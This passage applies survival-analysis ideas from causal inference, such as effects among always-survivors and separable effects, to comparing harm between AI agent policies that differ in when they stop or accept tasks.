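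In longer tasks, an agent may decide after every step whether to continue. Zhao, Stensrud and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference for All*, propose two further comparisons for patients followed over time. One covers the period when a patient would be alive under either treatment, and the other covers the extra time that one treatment provides. An evaluator could likewise compare harm over the steps that both policies reach on a task, then report separately what the longer-running policy does afterwards. Zhao and colleagues warn against relying on the last shared measurement alone, because a patient close to death under one treatment may be in the middle of their remaining life under the other. The last step before an agent gives up may be unrepresentative for a similar reason.

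Many agents have no separate gate, because a single language model decides and acts in the same stream of text. Stensrud and colleagues argue that unless researchers can describe a plausible way to separate the components, the practical use of any effect other than the effect on survival is unclear, including the effect among always-survivors. This criticism is weaker when an evaluator has run both policies on the same tasks. Even then, a developer cannot learn from the both-act effect how to change the way an agent acts without also changing which tasks it accepts.
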